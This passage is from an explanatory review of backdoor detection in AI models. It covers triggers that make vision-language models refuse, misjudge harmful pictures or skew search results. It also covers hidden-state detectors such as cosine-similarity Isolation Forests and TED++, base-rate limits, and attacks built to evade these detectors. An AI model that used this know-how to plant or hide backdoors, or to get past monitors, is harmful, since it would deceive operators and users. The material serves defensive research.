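In the refusal test, the trigger was the word "image", which the researchers added to ordinary questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then refused every question in two test sets. LLaVA, another model that answers questions about pictures, refused 98.7 per cent of 20,559 questions in one set and 99.8 per cent of 5,730 in the other. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The same kind of backdoor had several other effects:

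| Effect of the trigger | Models | Result on triggered inputs | Detector tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless question | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA | 98.7–100% refused | Qwen3-VL only |
| Calls a harmful picture harmless | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA | 100% misjudged | No |
| Names BMW as the make of another car | Qwen3-VL, LLaVA | 99.1–99.8% misnamed | No |
| Adds nudity or violence to a generated picture | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, FLUX-1 | 19–100% of pictures, depending on the model and prompts | No |
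| Moves search results towards one gender | BLIP | Women in the top result rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, or men from 30.8% to 75.9% | Yes |

The search backdoor was easier to notice than the others because it made the results worse. In the test that favoured women, steering reduced the share of searches in which BLIP put the correct picture first from 34.8 per cent to 11.7 per cent.

The word "image" would be a poor trigger for a real attacker. People often use it when they ask about pictures, so the operator would soon notice the model refusing these requests. The word can still be used to test whether steering leaves a trace in the hidden states.

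### How steering bends a trajectory

The detector relies on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Each layer usually makes only a small correction to the running total, so consecutive hidden states tend to point in similar directions. A large steering vector can disturb this pattern.

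In a model whose hidden states have only two entries, the state might be (10, 0) after one layer and (9.8, 2) after the next. The cosine between them is 98 / (10 × 10.002), or 0.98, an angle of about 12 degrees. If the trigger adds the steering vector (0, 10) to the second state, that state becomes (9.8, 12). The cosine falls to 98 / (10 × 15.49), or about 0.63, and the angle grows to 51 degrees.

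The drop does not recur at the next layer, because the steering vector stays in the running total. Suppose that layer adds (−0.2, 2) in both cases. The clean state moves from (9.8, 2) to (9.6, 4), with a cosine of 0.98. The steered state moves from (9.8, 12) to (9.6, 14), with a cosine of 0.996. The steered trajectory therefore has one unusually low similarity followed by one slightly higher than in the clean case. In a real model, later layers would also add different corrections in response to the altered state, which could change later similarities. The whole trajectory therefore gives a detector more information than the drop alone.

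### Building a baseline from clean inputs

Briglia and colleagues built a separate detector for each of the two models, in much the same way:

1. They collected clean inputs for the task. For BLIP these were descriptions of men and women for a picture search, and for Qwen3-VL they were harmless questions from VQAv2, a public collection of questions about photographs.
2. They ran each input through the backdoored model and recorded the hidden state after every layer.
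3. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of consecutive states. BLIP's text encoder has 12 such transitions, which gave 12 numbers per input. Qwen3-VL has 36, and the researchers took three measurements at each, which gave 108.
4. They trained an Isolation Forest, a program that finds outliers, on these lists of numbers.
5. They scored other clean inputs and used the scores to set a threshold.
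6. They computed the same numbers for each test input and flagged it if its score was on the suspicious side of the threshold.

Qwen3-VL has three measurements because it holds a separate vector for every token. One measurement joins these vectors into a single long one before comparing layers, and another compares their averages. The third uses only the last token's vector, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.

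This procedure does not require a trusted copy of the model or an example of the trigger, because the baseline comes from the suspect model. It therefore also works for a new architecture that has no trusted implementation.

The defender must find inputs without the trigger, but doesn't know what the trigger is. A rare trigger is unlikely to appear in them by chance. But if many of the training questions had contained the word "image", the detector would have classified steered trajectories as normal.

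### How an Isolation Forest finds outliers

An Isolation Forest measures how easily random cuts separate one point from the rest. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, describes the standard procedure. To build each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the data, picks one measurement at random and divides the sample at a random value between that measurement's lowest and highest values. It then divides each part in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The forest contains many such trees.

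Suppose five clean inputs have similarities of 0.90, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 at one transition. The first cut falls somewhere between 0.90 and 0.99. Two times out of three it lands below 0.96 and isolates the input at 0.90. Isolating the input at 0.97 takes at least two cuts, because it has neighbours on both sides.

The training data contain only clean inputs, so a steered input does not affect where the cuts fall. If its similarity at this transition is 0.63, it lies below every possible cut and follows the same short branch as the input at 0.90. This tree gives both the same score, even though the steered input is far outside the normal range and the input at 0.90 is at its edge. The forest can separate them only if the steered input is also unusual at other transitions.

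The final score depends on h, the average number of cuts needed to isolate the input across all the trees:

score = −2^(−h/c),

where c is the average number of cuts for a random tree of the same size. An input that takes exactly c cuts scores −0.5. In scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the documentation of a widely used version, ordinary points score closer to 0 and outliers closer to −1. The default cut-off is −0.5, and each tree uses up to 256 points, which makes c about 10.2.

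Briglia and colleagues set their thresholds at −0.573 for Qwen3-VL and −0.488 for BLIP. If they used scikit-learn's default settings, the Qwen3-VL detector flags inputs that take up to about 8.2 cuts on average, and the BLIP detector flags those that take up to about 10.6. BLIP's threshold can therefore flag some inputs that the default cut-off would pass.

### Detection rates on two tasks

| Model and task | Measurements per input | Triggered inputs flagged | False-positive rate |
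|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, picture search | 12 | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusal | 108 | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-VL. The researchers set the detector's threshold on 500 clean prompts, then tested it on 500 others and found 13 false positives. The true false-positive rate is likely between about 1.5 and 4.4 per cent, and the detection rate above 99 per cent (95 per cent confidence intervals), as long as future inputs resemble those in the test.

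For BLIP, they set the threshold to flag 10 per cent of clean inputs, and it flagged 9.93 per cent. They call the Qwen3-VL procedure stricter, so the BLIP threshold and false-positive rate may come from the same clean inputs. If so, the 9.93 per cent mostly reflects their choice of threshold and is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag new clean inputs.

The perfect score for Qwen3-VL also suggests that steering changed more than one transition. With scikit-learn's default settings, a branch contains at most eight cuts, and each cut uses one of 108 measurements. Most branches would therefore use none of the three measurements from a single transition. The later layers probably responded to the steering vector, and the forest detected those changes too.

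Briglia and colleagues report one detection rate and one false-positive rate for each model, but no AUROC. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could move the threshold, but the published figures don't show how many triggered inputs the detector would then miss.

### Tracing an alert to a word

An alert indicates that a trajectory was unusual but not why. Briglia and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each part of the text influenced the detector's score. They then removed the most influential part and ran the detector again to see whether the alert disappeared.

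For Qwen3-VL, the most influential token was "image" or "images" in 499 of 500 triggered prompts. Removing the most influential token cleared the alert in 491 of the 500.

For BLIP, the trigger in this test was a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter. The procedure picked the word containing it in 1,410 of 1,500 cases (94.0 per cent), and removing or correcting that word cleared the alert in 1,318 (87.8 per cent). The second figure understates how well removal worked, because the detector had flagged only 1,386 of the 1,500 inputs, and about 95 per cent of those alerts cleared.

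The researchers describe different triggers for the search attack, the words "male" and "female". The detector's results for the Cyrillic letter may not carry over to those words.

An operator can test a suspect word by comparing the model's answers with and without it. Suppose the road company uses a model like Qwen3-VL to answer questions about its gate photographs, and an alert flags the word "image". The company can add the word to a dozen unrelated questions. If the model answers the original questions but refuses all the altered ones, the company has found a reproducible trigger, which is much better evidence than the alert.

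The attribution figures cover only triggered inputs. A false alarm also has a most influential word, so the company would often test a harmless word.

### Separating the trigger word from the steering

A triggered input could produce an unusual trajectory because it contains the trigger words or because the trigger switches on the steering vector. Running the detector on an unmodified model, with the same trigger words in the text, would separate the two effects, but Briglia and colleagues report no such test.

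For Qwen3-VL, the steering vector is by far the more likely cause. "Image" is an ordinary word and seems unlikely to make all 500 questions look abnormal by itself. The triggered questions are also unlikely to have been unusual in some other way, because when the word was removed, only nine of the 500 (1.8 per cent) still raised an alert, which is close to the rate for clean questions.

The Cyrillic letter is harder to rule out as a cause. A tokenizer built mainly for English would probably split a word containing it into unfamiliar pieces, which could change BLIP's hidden states without any steering. Correcting the word would then clear the alert whether the letter or steering had caused it, so the removal test can't distinguish the two for BLIP. A simple filter for words that mix alphabets would also have caught this trigger without using hidden states.

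In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) ran the missing comparison on weight backdoors. They measured the cosine similarity between consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B, a language model, in clean and backdoored versions, each with clean and triggered text. The similarities stayed stable when the clean model processed triggered text but changed sharply in the early and middle layers of the backdoored model. The trigger alone therefore did not cause the disturbance. These are averages for one attack on one model, so they support the principle behind the detector but do not establish its detection rate.

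Min and colleagues used the observation to remove backdoors rather than detect them. They fine-tuned each model on 100 clean examples, adding small disturbances to the input to imitate a trigger and penalising low similarity between layers. In one case, this reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 0.53 per cent. They tested only backdoors created by poisoned training data. An architectural backdoor might be harder to remove this way, because T(x) is 0 on clean examples and the steering vector would therefore never be applied during fine-tuning.

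### Ten true alarms among 2,600 false ones

Suppose the road company's model receives 100,000 questions, of which ten contain the trigger. At the rates measured for Qwen3-VL, the detector flags all ten. It also flags 2.6 per cent of the other 99,990, or about 2,600, so only about one alert in 261 is correct. If a person needs a minute to check each alert, checking them all takes more than 43 hours.

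The false-positive rate is the same as in the experiment, but triggered inputs are much rarer. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If a share π of inputs is triggered, the share of alerts that are correct is

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Half of the inputs in the Qwen3-VL test were triggered. With smaller shares, the same detector would produce these results:

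| Triggered inputs per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,300 | 97.5% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,548 | 44% |
| 100 | 100 | 2,597 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 2,600 | 0.4% |

The BLIP detector would do worse. Of ten triggered searches among 100,000, it would catch about nine and raise more than 9,900 false alarms.

Abbasi and colleagues found the same problem in monitors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an AI agent's actions. In the 11 published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. One detector in their own tests had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

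For half of the alerts to be correct in the road company's case, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent, which is 260 times lower than the measured rate. Five hundred clean prompts are too few to establish such a rate. Even if the detector had raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could have been around 0.6 per cent. The researchers would need about 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.01 per cent.

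An operator can use a detector with many false alarms by responding to alerts automatically. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) suggest sending suspicious requests to a safer model while the main one handles the rest. The road company could send the 2,610 flagged questions to a trusted model that is slower or less capable. About 2.6 per cent of its honest users would get worse service, but nobody would have to review the alerts.

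The company could also combine alerts with attribution. If a rare word appears in ten questions and all ten raise alerts attributed to it, this is very unlikely to be chance, because only 2.6 per cent of clean questions raise alerts. The word might still be harmless but unfamiliar to the model, so the company would have to test it. Briglia and colleagues did not try this approach, and it would not help with a trigger used only once.

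### Clean inputs of an unfamiliar kind

The calculation above assumes that real users ask questions like the clean prompts in the test. VQAv2 consists of short English questions about everyday photographs. The road company's users might write in Polish, paste in a long complaint or upload a scanned insurance form. Briglia and colleagues did not test whether the detector would flag such inputs, and their forest had no information to distinguish an unfamiliar question from a steered one.

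This is a known weakness of detectors that learn only from harmless examples. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) studies it for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers trained a simple detector on LLaVA's hidden states for 414 harmless inputs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994 when the harmless test inputs came from the same collection. But the paper finds that detectors of this general type tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless prompts for malicious ones, and so reject too many legitimate requests.

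The paper's remedy is to give the detector examples of malicious inputs as well, and to measure whether a new input is closer to these or to the harmless ones. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no malicious examples to provide. A company could create steered trajectories by adding its own vectors to a clean model, but an attacker's vector might not have a similar effect.

Abbasi and colleagues show that a detector that scores well on familiar data may not do so on other data. They trained several detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of them reached 0.996 when its training and test records both came from the second collection. These detectors used logs rather than hidden states, so the figures do not predict how the trajectory detector would do.

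The mix of clean inputs also affects the proportion of alerts that are correct, even when the attack rate stays the same. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, varying the share of harmless but suspicious-looking sessions changed that proportion from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. A company that installs a trajectory detector should therefore set the threshold using its own users' questions rather than a public collection, and reset it as those questions change. Wen and colleagues recommend similar updates for their monitor.

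### Monitors that use the model's words

Wen and colleagues detect an active backdoor without reading hidden states. Many services speed up a large language model by having a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* records the acceptance rate. If a trigger makes the large model depart from its normal answer, a clean draft model will not predict the change, so the rate usually drops.

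For each token, the expected acceptance rate is the overlap between the two models' predictions. Suppose the small model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "red" 0.3, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the large model accepts 90 per cent of the small model's drafts. If a trigger makes the large model give "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 and the two colours 0.01 each, the overlap falls to 0.02.

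The method adds almost no computation for a service that already drafts tokens this way, and it should in principle respond to a steering vector that changes the answer. Wen and colleagues tested it on four kinds of weight backdoor, but not on architectural backdoors. Its threshold also comes from clean traffic, so the same base-rate calculation applies.

A model can also learn to report when it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to detect steering vectors in their own calculations. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms on the clean tests. But the training did not help the models resist steering. It made them more susceptible on one set of factual questions, and they also complied with more harmful requests. An operator would therefore give up some safety to get the warning.

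### An active backdoor and the code behind it

Briglia and colleagues' detector reads hidden states while the model runs and never examines a code file or a computation graph, although their abstract describes a defence that "inspects the executable logic distributed with model artifacts". The section on the detector states its aim more accurately, as catching use of the backdoor at runtime rather than finding the injected code.

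The difference matters most before installation. When T(x) is 0, the backdoored model has the same hidden states as the original, so its trajectories on clean inputs contain no information about the backdoor. The road company could run a million clean questions through the detector and get the same alerts whether or not the model had a backdoor, so a trial period without alerts is no evidence that the model is safe.

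The detector can help only once someone uses the trigger, but that may still be early enough, because the hidden states for a question exist before the model writes any of its answer. An operator could hold the answer back until the detector has scored the question, which would add a short delay.

Even a correct alert does not show where the trigger logic is. Briglia and colleagues note that an alert does not prove that a model has an architectural backdoor, and experiments by Min and colleagues suggest that a weight backdoor could also produce an unusual trajectory.

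If the architecture is well known and trusted code for it is available, a company that has identified a trigger can load the downloaded weights into that code and run the same triggered question through both the uploader's version and the trusted one. With an architectural backdoor, the two sets of hidden states should match, apart from small rounding differences, up to the layer where the added logic acts, and differ from there on. A reviewer would then know which part of the code to read. If the states match throughout and both versions misbehave, the uploader's model code is not the cause, and the weights are the most likely one. Briglia and colleagues did not test this procedure.

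They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could weaken the signal their detector relies on, but they did not test the detector against one. Other researchers have run such tests on detectors for image classifiers.

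## Layer-by-layer neighbour ranks in image classifiers

Researchers have built hidden-state detectors for image classifiers since at least 2018, and others have designed backdoors to evade them for almost as long. Their research concerns backdoors in model weights, most of them planted through poisoned training data.

### Separate groups and unusual statistics

Suppose the plate reader sorts a picture of each character into one of 36 classes, and a weight backdoor makes it read a "7" with a sticker as a "1". The model labels a real "1" by its shape, but the stickered "7" largely by its sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected the last hidden layer to reflect this difference. Their method takes all the training images the model assigns to one class, reduces each hidden state to ten numbers and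 splits the images into two groups. If an attacker has poisoned the class, one group should contain nearly all the poisoned images.

In the first tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activation clustering sorted 99.97 per cent of images correctly when a tenth of the data was poisoned, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. The researchers saw no obvious way around their defence, but they assumed that the attacker could alter only the training data, whereas someone who uploads a finished model also controls how it is trained.

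Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave their attacker that control. They trained models on the normal task and the backdoor, and also to keep the hidden states of triggered and clean images alike. To favour the defender, they then removed whichever group had the larger share of poisoned images and retrained each model on the rest. An ordinary backdoor then worked on at most 1.9 per cent of triggered images, but the concealed one still worked on 74 to 96 per cent. The concealed backdoor also survived spectral signatures, a check for images whose hidden states stand out from the rest of their class, and still worked on 90 to 97 per cent after retraining.

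The road company could not use either check, because both need the original training data. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, which examines each input as it arrives and needs only about 30 clean images per class. The researchers designed it to detect triggers that vary from one image to the next.

In many image classifiers, a hidden state consists of channels, each of which maps where one feature appears in the picture. Beatrix measures how strongly pairs of channels respond in the same places by multiplying their values at each position and adding the results. Two channels that both have the values (2, 0) give 4, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) give 0, although each channel's average is 1 in both cases. A trigger can therefore change these sums without changing the averages. Beatrix flags an input if its sums fall far outside the range for clean images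 of the predicted class.

Ma and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.1 per cent against varying triggers, compared with 36.9 per cent for the best earlier method. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, and is high only if both are high.

### Ranking clean neighbours at every layer

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, gave Beatrix a harder test, using a trigger that varied between images and worked on only one class of image. Beatrix caught between 82.5 and 100 per cent of the images that activated the backdoor. But on two of three image collections, it also flagged 47 and 63 per cent of the images that contained a trigger but did not activate the backdoor. The researchers counted these as false positives, though an operator might welcome them as early evidence of a backdoor.

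Their own detector, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), follows each image through many layers. At each layer it measures how close the image is to clean examples of the class the model finally predicts. It expresses closeness as a rank, such as "fourth closest", because ranks can be compared between a layer of 500 numbers and one of 50,000, while raw distances cannot.

1. The defender collects m clean images from each of c classes and records their hidden states at every layer.
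2. The model classifies a new image.
3. At each layer, TED sorts all c × m clean images by their distance from the new one.
4. It records the position of the first clean image from the predicted class. The positions K₁, K₂, … up to the last layer form the image's rank sequence.
5. TED computes the same sequence for each clean image, leaving that image out of its own ranking. It learns what clean sequences look like and sets a threshold that rejects a chosen share of them, usually 5 per cent.

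In a small example, a network has five layers and three classes, "1", "7" and "B". The defender has four clean images of each class, 12 in total. TED checks two new images, a clean "1" and a "7" with the sticker, which the model classifies as "1". For each, TED looks for the nearest of the defender's clean "1" images.

| Layer | Clean images nearest to the clean "1", in order | Rank | Clean images nearest to the stickered "7", in order | Rank |
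|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, B, **1** | 3 | 7, 7, B, 7, **1** | 5 |
| 2 | **1** | 1 | 7, 7, 7, B, 7, **1** | 6 |
| 3 | **1** | 1 | 7, 7, 7, **1** | 4 |
| 4 | **1** | 1 | 7, **1** | 2 |
| 5 | **1** | 1 | **1** | 1 |

The early layers respond mostly to shapes and textures, so the stickered "7" starts out among the other sevens and reaches the images of "1" only at the end. Its ranks are (5, 6, 4, 2, 1), compared with (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the clean picture. Both pictures have rank 1 in the last layer, so a detector that compared only that layer would miss the difference.

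TED caught every image that activated the new backdoor on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Its false-positive rate on images without a trigger was between 4.6 and 5.5 per cent, close to the chosen 5 per cent. With a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, TED flagged 0.7 per cent of inputs to a clean model and caught 92.4 per cent of triggered images in a backdoored one.

TED's performance can depend heavily on which layers it uses. In a test on a four-layer network with a different backdoor, its AUROC was 0.74 with only the convolutional layers and 0.98 with the other layer types included. Adding those layers made much less difference in a deeper network.

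### TED's own tests against an adaptive attacker

An attacker might try to repeat Tan and Shokri's approach by training the model to produce ordinary rank sequences. This is harder than matching hidden states directly because a small change in a weight usually leaves every rank the same, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the weight.

Mo and colleagues therefore tried three indirect approaches, which rewarded the model for moving the hidden states of triggered images towards those of clean ones. TED still caught every triggered image, with an AUROC of 0.99. However, they ran these tests only on MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets. One approach acted only on the last hidden layer and another only on the first few, so the trigger could still show in the layers in between.

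They also tried having the attacker mislabel some of the clean training images. TED's detection rate stayed at 100 per cent until more than a fifth of a class was mislabelled, and fell to 50 per cent when half was. By then the model also misclassified about half of the clean images in the affected class, which an ordinary accuracy test would expose.

These results are encouraging, but they cover a handful of attacks that the detector's designers thought of. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that TED would fail against a backdoor that kept triggered images close to clean images of the target class at every layer.

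### Too few neighbours, and neighbours too far away

In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in TED without designing a new attack. Two of the five researchers had also worked on TED.

TED needs a fair number of clean images. According to the paper's text, TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is below 0.7 when the defender has fewer than 100, but the detailed results are less severe. The average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.84 with 100 clean images, 0.83 with 50 and 0.69 with 20. Results varied widely between attacks, however, and with 50 images the AUROC was below 0.7 for three of the nine.

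With only two clean images per class, the nearest "1" may be an odd-looking one, and its rank then provides little information about the new image. In one test on traffic signs with so few images, TED's AUROC was 0.14, far worse than guessing. TED usually rated triggered images as more normal than clean ones.

The other weakness would remain even with more clean images. A rank shows which clean image is nearest but not how near it is, so a triggered image can leave the region where clean images lie and still have a clean "1" as its closest neighbour.

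Le and colleagues plotted hidden states from four layers of a backdoored CIFAR-10 model to look for this pattern. Clean and triggered images lay together in the earliest of the four. The triggered images then moved away from the clean region, although most still had the best possible rank, and rejoined the clean images near the end. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they illustrate the problem but are weaker evidence for it than the detection results.

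### A tube around the clean images

TED++ keeps the ranks and adds a limit on distance. Le and colleagues picture the clean hidden states of each class as lying on a curved surface, surrounded by a tube that allows for normal variation. The surface can't be observed directly, so the detector estimates the tube's radius from the distances between clean images.

At each layer l, TED++ finds the clean image of the predicted class that is closest to the new image x. If that distance is dₗ, the tube's radius is τₗ and the defender has |V| clean images in total, the adjusted rank is

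Rₗ(x) = |V| if dₗ > τₗ, and Rₗ(x) = Kₗ otherwise.

An image outside the tube thus gets the worst possible rank, whatever its neighbours are. An image inside keeps its normal rank.

The radius depends on the nearest half of the clean images in a class, because one odd image could otherwise widen the tube. The paper is not entirely consistent about the calculation. Its main formula would give a radius of zero with two images per class, which would put nearly every input outside the tube. The calculation in a later passage uses the distance from the nearest clean image to its own neighbours, which avoids this problem and fits the reported results better.

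Now suppose an attacker has improved the backdoor in the five-layer example, so that a stickered "7" has the same ranks as the clean "1":

| Layer | Normal rank | Distance to nearest clean "1" | Tube radius | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 |

TED would pass this image, since its sequence is (3, 1, 1, 1, 1). TED++ works with (3, 1, 12, 12, 1) instead.

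To turn a sequence into a score, TED++ uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of number lists. TED++ learns these patterns from the clean sequences. It then rebuilds each new sequence R(x) as closely as it can from them, which gives R̂(x), and computes the error

e(x) = |R(x) − R̂(x)|².

It flags the image if the error exceeds a threshold that the defender sets using clean images.

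Suppose the clean sequences average (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and vary only in the first layer. The clean "1" differs from this average by (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which the learned pattern reproduces exactly, so its error is 0. The improved stickered "7" differs by (1, 0, 11, 11, 0), and the pattern reproduces the 1 but neither 11, so its error is 11² + 11² = 242. If the images from the cruder backdoor in the earlier table had stayed inside the tube, the error would still have been 5² + 3² + 1² = 35.

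### TED++ with five clean images per class

Le and colleagues tested both detectors on nine kinds of weight backdoor, using the same image classifier, ResNet-18. The table gives the AUROC when the defender has only five clean images per class, a total of 50 for CIFAR-10 and 215 for the traffic signs.

| Kind of backdoor | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | Traffic signs: TED | Traffic signs: TED++ |
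|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Faint pattern over the picture | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Patch, designed to blend hidden states | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Faint pattern, designed to blend hidden states | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pattern fitted to the model | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
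| Trigger that varies with the image | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Fixed trigger that works on one class | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Varying trigger that works on one class | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| **Average** | **0.83** | **0.97** | **0.91** | **0.96** |

TED++ scores higher than TED in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and its largest gains are where TED was weakest. It also depends less on the number of clean images. With two clean images per class, it averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on traffic signs, while TED averaged 0.69 and 0.65.

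Small differences in the table mean little, because the test sets seem to have been small. All 72 AUROCs the paper reports for the two detectors on CIFAR-10, with two to 20 clean images per class, are multiples of 0.0004, the step that 50 triggered and 50 clean test images would produce, since they form 2,500 pairs. With so few images, an AUROC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.04. The average improvement on CIFAR-10 is too large for this error to explain, but TED's lead on warped images might be chance.

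The abstract reports gains of up to 14 per cent over the next-best method. On traffic signs, the average AUROC of TED++ was 14 per cent higher than that of IBD-PSC, a detector that scales up some of a model's parameters and checks whether its answer changes. But TED scored higher than IBD-PSC there, and the gain over TED was 5.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where IBD-PSC came second, the gain was about 9 per cent. The paper also gives an average F1 of 0.958 for TED++ on CIFAR-10, but the nine individual scores average 0.921.

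TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, was harder. TED++ averaged an AUROC of 0.89 over four attacks, against 0.82 for IBD-PSC and 0.69 for TED. IBD-PSC beat TED++ on three of the four, scoring between 0.95 and 1.00, but scored only 0.34 on the other, whose trigger varied and worked on only one class. TED++ scored 0.79 on that attack. A company might therefore do better with both detectors than with either alone, although running two would also produce more false alarms.

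If the defender has no clean examples for some classes, TED++ uses the most likely class that has them. With 40 per cent of the classes missing, its average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on traffic signs.

Le and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the tube. Two of their nine backdoors were designed to blend hidden states, but both come from work that appeared before TED. The tube may also be easier for an attacker to target than the ranks. A distance changes smoothly as the weights change, so training can reduce it directly, much as Tan and Shokri's training reduced the differences between hidden states. Staying inside the tube at every layer while still changing the final answer may be difficult, but these tests can't show how difficult, because none of the backdoors was designed to do it.

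### One detector per class, and some layers before others

*TED-LaST* (June 2025) appeared four months before TED++ and focuses on backdoors designed to distort the rank sequences. An attacker can exploit the way TED pools the sequences of all classes and gives no special emphasis to the layers where a trigger is most visible.

Pooling the classes is a problem because normal ranks differ between them. Clean pictures of "B" might lie among pictures of "8" in the early layers and often have ranks of 5 or 6 there, whereas clean pictures of "1" nearly always have a rank of 1. If a "7" with a sticker on it is classified as "1" and has a rank of 5, that rank is ordinary in the pooled data but very unusual for a "1". *TED-LaST* therefore builds a separate detector for each predicted class.

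The method also gives the layers different weights. In a network with 30 layers, a careful attacker might leave a small disturbance in only two. Normal variation in the other 28 could then hide it in a score that weights all layers equally. Giving more weight to informative layers makes the disturbance easier to detect, as long as the attacker can't predict which layers those are and smooth them first.

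These changes let the detector catch backdoors that evade TED, including one the researchers designed to do so. But neither change adds a limit on distance, so a triggered image could still pass if it drifts far from the clean region but keeps ordinary ranks.

Separate detectors are also likely to need more clean images, because each one learns from a single class. With five images for each of the plate reader's 36 characters, TED would learn from 180 sequences, but each separate detector would learn from only five. The road company could probably collect more pictures of all but the rare letters from its own camera.

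The two improved detectors solve different problems, and combining the tube with the separate detectors seems worth trying. Le and colleagues did not include TED-LaST in their comparison, so the published figures do not show which is better against an adaptive attacker.

### From classifiers to text generators and altered code

All three detectors rely on a predicted class and on clean examples with known labels, and a text generator has neither in the same sense. Treating each possible next token as a class would work poorly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even five examples of each would require half a million texts. Many tokens are also interchangeable, and a backdoor's effect may appear in the answer as a whole rather than in its first word.

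None of the three papers tests a model that generates text. The closest experiment, by Mo and colleagues, used the language model BERT to classify tweets as toxic or harmless. The attacker had edited the numbers that represent a single trigger word. TED flagged 92 to 95 per cent of triggered tweets, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.95, but also flagged 19 to 21 per cent of clean ones. That is too many false alarms for most services, though two rival detectors did worse. The researchers also had to adapt the method to record the ranks of several neighbours instead of one. The result shows that neighbour ranks carry some information in language models, but only for a task with two labels.

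The papers do not test architectural backdoors either. Le and colleagues mention attacks that alter a model's architecture in their survey of the field, but the nine backdoors they test all came from poisoned data or a manipulated training process.

Ranks may work on simple architectural backdoors. Suppose the trigger logic bypasses the plate reader's layers and changes only the final answer from "7" to "1". The hidden states would remain those of a "7" throughout, so the nearest clean "1" would have a poor rank even in the last hidden layer. This should stand out more than a weight backdoor, whose triggered images end up among the "1"s. However, clean characters that the model misreads might have similar ranks and add to the false alarms.

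Someone who writes the model code also controls how the hidden states are calculated, so a more careful attacker could try to make those states look ordinary. Unlike a weight backdoor, added code wouldn't need training to do this.

Briglia and colleagues successfully tested a detector for architectural backdoors on two vision-language models, one of which generates text. Their detector uses cosine similarity and needs no class labels, so its success does not show that neighbour ranks would also work. Running TED++ on image classifiers with architectural backdoors like those of Langford and colleagues would test this, and those classifiers already have class labels and publicly available clean images.

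## Searching language-model weights for unknown triggers

Even if the road company loads its language model's weights into trusted code, any backdoor in the weights will remain. The company doesn't know the trigger, so it can't ask the same questions with and without it and compare the answers, and its test questions will probably never contain it. An audit before installation therefore has to find the trigger, or some other trace of the backdoor, in the weights.

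There are too many possible trigger phrases to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows more than 10²² sequences of five tokens. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 narrows the search by extracting text that the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner works.

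### From memorised text to ten candidates

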